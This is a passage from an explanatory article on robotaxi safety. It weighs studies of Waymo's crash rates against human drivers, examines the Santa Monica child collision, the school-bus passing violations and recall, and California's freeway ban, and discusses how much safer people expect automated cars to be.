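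Waymo and human drivers also split their miles differently between the cities, which could distort the total. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

The study is less informative about particular kinds of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another car 91% less often than human drivers did, but their three crashes with cyclists are consistent with a rate anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to nearly four times as high. Nobody died in Waymo's crashes, but human drivers have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so this is weak evidence that the cars kill fewer people.

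Crashes that caused injury were 81% less common, partly because 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026) estimates the size of this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering all the companies that report to NHTSA. Among the more serious crashes, 66% of those involving human-driven cars and 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody. The figure for driverless cars with someone on board was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap.

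Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which crashes people would report is subjective. They counted every "maybe" against Waymo, which probably makes their estimate cautious. The result covers only Waymo, because the other companies don't publish enough mileage to calculate a rate. They also say that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

### Studies with more miles

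Waymo's own researchers have published larger comparisons. The latest in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to a summary by Human Progress, the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists.

A later analysis, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million miles, up to September 2025. Robotaxis do much of their driving in dense areas and late at night, when people crash more. Human drivers who covered the same mix of places and hours would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the general population. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal one (interval 78% to 100%).

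Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

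All these studies rely on Waymo's mileage figures, and Waymo employees wrote most of the studies. But the IIHS study was independent, used a different method, and also found a large reduction. It is fairly safe to conclude that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average driver on the roads and in the years studied.

### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that she came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. It adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

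That would be a large difference, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed and is more than five times as great at 14 mph as at 6. But the comparison presumably starts with the human driver also doing 17 mph, since that was the car's speed when the girl appeared. It therefore shows that the car reacted well, but not whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

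With steady braking, a car's speed squared falls by the same amount over every metre, so we can estimate the effect of a lower speed. The car slowed from 17 mph to 6, which reduced its speed squared by 17² − 6², or 253. At 15 mph, its speed squared would have been only 225, so with the same braking distance it would have stopped before reaching the girl. The modelled human slowed only from 17 mph to 14 before the impact, a reduction of 17² − 14², or 93. From 10 mph, the same reduction would have cut the speed to under 3 mph, and a slower driver also covers less ground before starting to brake. An attentive person doing 10 could therefore have done better than the car did at 17. This assumes that the girl would have stepped out at the same distance in front of a slower car, which we can't know.

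The posted limits don't settle what speed was right. The car hit her where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph school zone, according to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Santa Monica Next, a local news site, infers in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments before. That is possible, but a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could also reach 17 mph within about 20 feet by accelerating normally.

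The surroundings give a stronger reason to slow down. NHTSA (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, during school drop-off hours. It opened an investigation into whether the car showed "appropriate caution". A careful driver might well have gone past at 10 mph in case a child stepped out from between the cars. If so, the car did better than the attentive driver in Waymo's model but fell short of the careful driver in British law. Many parents may still drive down that road at 17 mph or faster.

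### The school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing, although the rules differ for wide or divided roads. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar cases since the start of the school year. In one, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), the car passed the bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

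The cars often did stop at first, but then moved off again. According to the recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on. Getting out of a bus's way is normally considerate, but the software also had the rule that protects the children and should have put that rule first.

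Waymo installed a software fix by 17 November. Three days later the district asked it to stop running cars while pupils were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). By 1 December the district had counted a twentieth violation. Waymo's recall of about 3,000 cars that month formally recorded the fix it had already installed. Its chief safety officer said the fix had made the cars "better than human drivers" around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

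The violations continued, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January.

One of them, on 12 January, had a different cause. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus during that stop.

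The car was right to stop, but it drove on because a person made a mistake. A system that checks doubtful cases with a human needs some way to handle a wrong answer. Here, the car could have stayed stopped for as long as its cameras showed flashing lights, or asked a second person. The other five vehicles probably had human drivers, so the Waymo did nothing unusual by the standard of typical driving on that road that morning.

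On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the correction had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

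Nobody has published the figures needed to test Waymo's claim that its cars are better than people at stopping for school buses. Blad cites an estimate that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year, and Waymo says its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. But a comparison needs the share of encounters that end in a violation, for human drivers and Waymo's cars on the same roads. Cameras on Austin's school buses record both, so the district and Waymo could probably calculate these rates together.

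### Waymo's suspension from California's freeways

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused them after its cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. It began gradually resuming the trips in late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day in San Francisco, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

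On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working even after Waymo had tried to correct the problem. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo says the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and it has suspended driverless freeway trips in its other cities too. Its cars still run on ordinary streets in California.

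The IIHS result doesn't contradict the department, because the study covered neither freeways nor the months in question. Even a study that covered both might not have revealed the problem. Construction closures make up a small part of all driving, so a car could handle them badly and still have an excellent average.

### Fewer crashes, and fewer violations

A car can have a low crash rate and still break the rules often, because most violations don't end in a crash. Suppose human drivers commit 1,000 violations per million miles and one in 500 of these causes a crash, while automated cars commit 1,500 and one in 5,000 does. Violations would then cause 2 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.3 for automated cars, which is 85% fewer even though the automated cars break the rules 50% more often.

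Something similar may be true of Waymo's cars around school buses. According to its recall documents, the sensors and software for avoiding people kept working fully while the cars drove past the buses. This probably made each violation less dangerous than the same violation by a distracted driver. But the rule against passing a stopped school bus also protects people the software misses, as does the complete stop that Tesla's cars skipped. Children also learn to rely on the bus rule when they cross.

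Waymo said in January that none of the Austin events had involved a collision, but 23 violations are too few to show that the risk of one was low. Even if each violation had a 12% chance of ending in a collision, which nobody thinks was the case, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

We therefore need to measure compliance separately, by counting violations per opportunity, such as per stopped bus, red light or construction closure. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* notes that the IIHS study covers only collisions, and so leaves out cars that pass school buses, park in cycle lanes or block emergency vehicles. Under Britain's Act, a vehicle must likewise travel both "safely" and "legally" to qualify as self-driving, and it counts as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low.

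The opposite mistake is to treat every violation as a sign that the cars are dangerous overall. Someone choosing between a Waymo and an average driver for a trip across Phoenix would have good reason to choose the Waymo, even if its software handled school buses badly. But the school district in Austin had to decide whether to let the cars near its pupils twice a day.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

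Many people want automated cars to be much safer than the average driver. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan reported three studies with more than 4,500 participants, who were reluctant to use self-driving cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. The researchers attribute this partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average.

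The second reason affects how people read a crash statistic. Suppose a woman believes that she crashes half as often as the average driver. A car that crashes 68% less than average then seems only 36% safer than she is, and one that crashes 40% less seems worse. Some people are much safer than the typical driver, though most can't be, and a sober, careful driver is right to think that the average includes many people who are neither. To judge whether the car is safer than she is, she would learn more from a comparison with careful drivers than from a larger study of average ones.

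Some experts also think that the bar should rise as the fleets grow. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that human drivers are a reasonable starting point but that expansion requires cars that are "magnitudes safer". By then Waymo was reporting 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over 270 million miles. That makes its cars between five and six times as safe by this measure, whereas a tenfold improvement would require 90% fewer crashes. Waymo claims a larger reduction, 95%, for crashes with serious injuries.

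Crashes also become more visible as a fleet grows. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company expanded its fleet there, although its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Residents who notice the accidents but don't know how many miles the cars drive could reasonably believe that the cars were getting worse.

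People's demands may also depend on the kind of failure, which a question about overall safety can't reveal. The school district wanted the cars off the road at certain hours whatever their crash rate, and the DMV acted on incidents in which nobody was hurt. A more useful survey would ask separately how many crashes people would accept, how many illegal passes of school buses, and how many mistakes that a human driver would hardly ever make.
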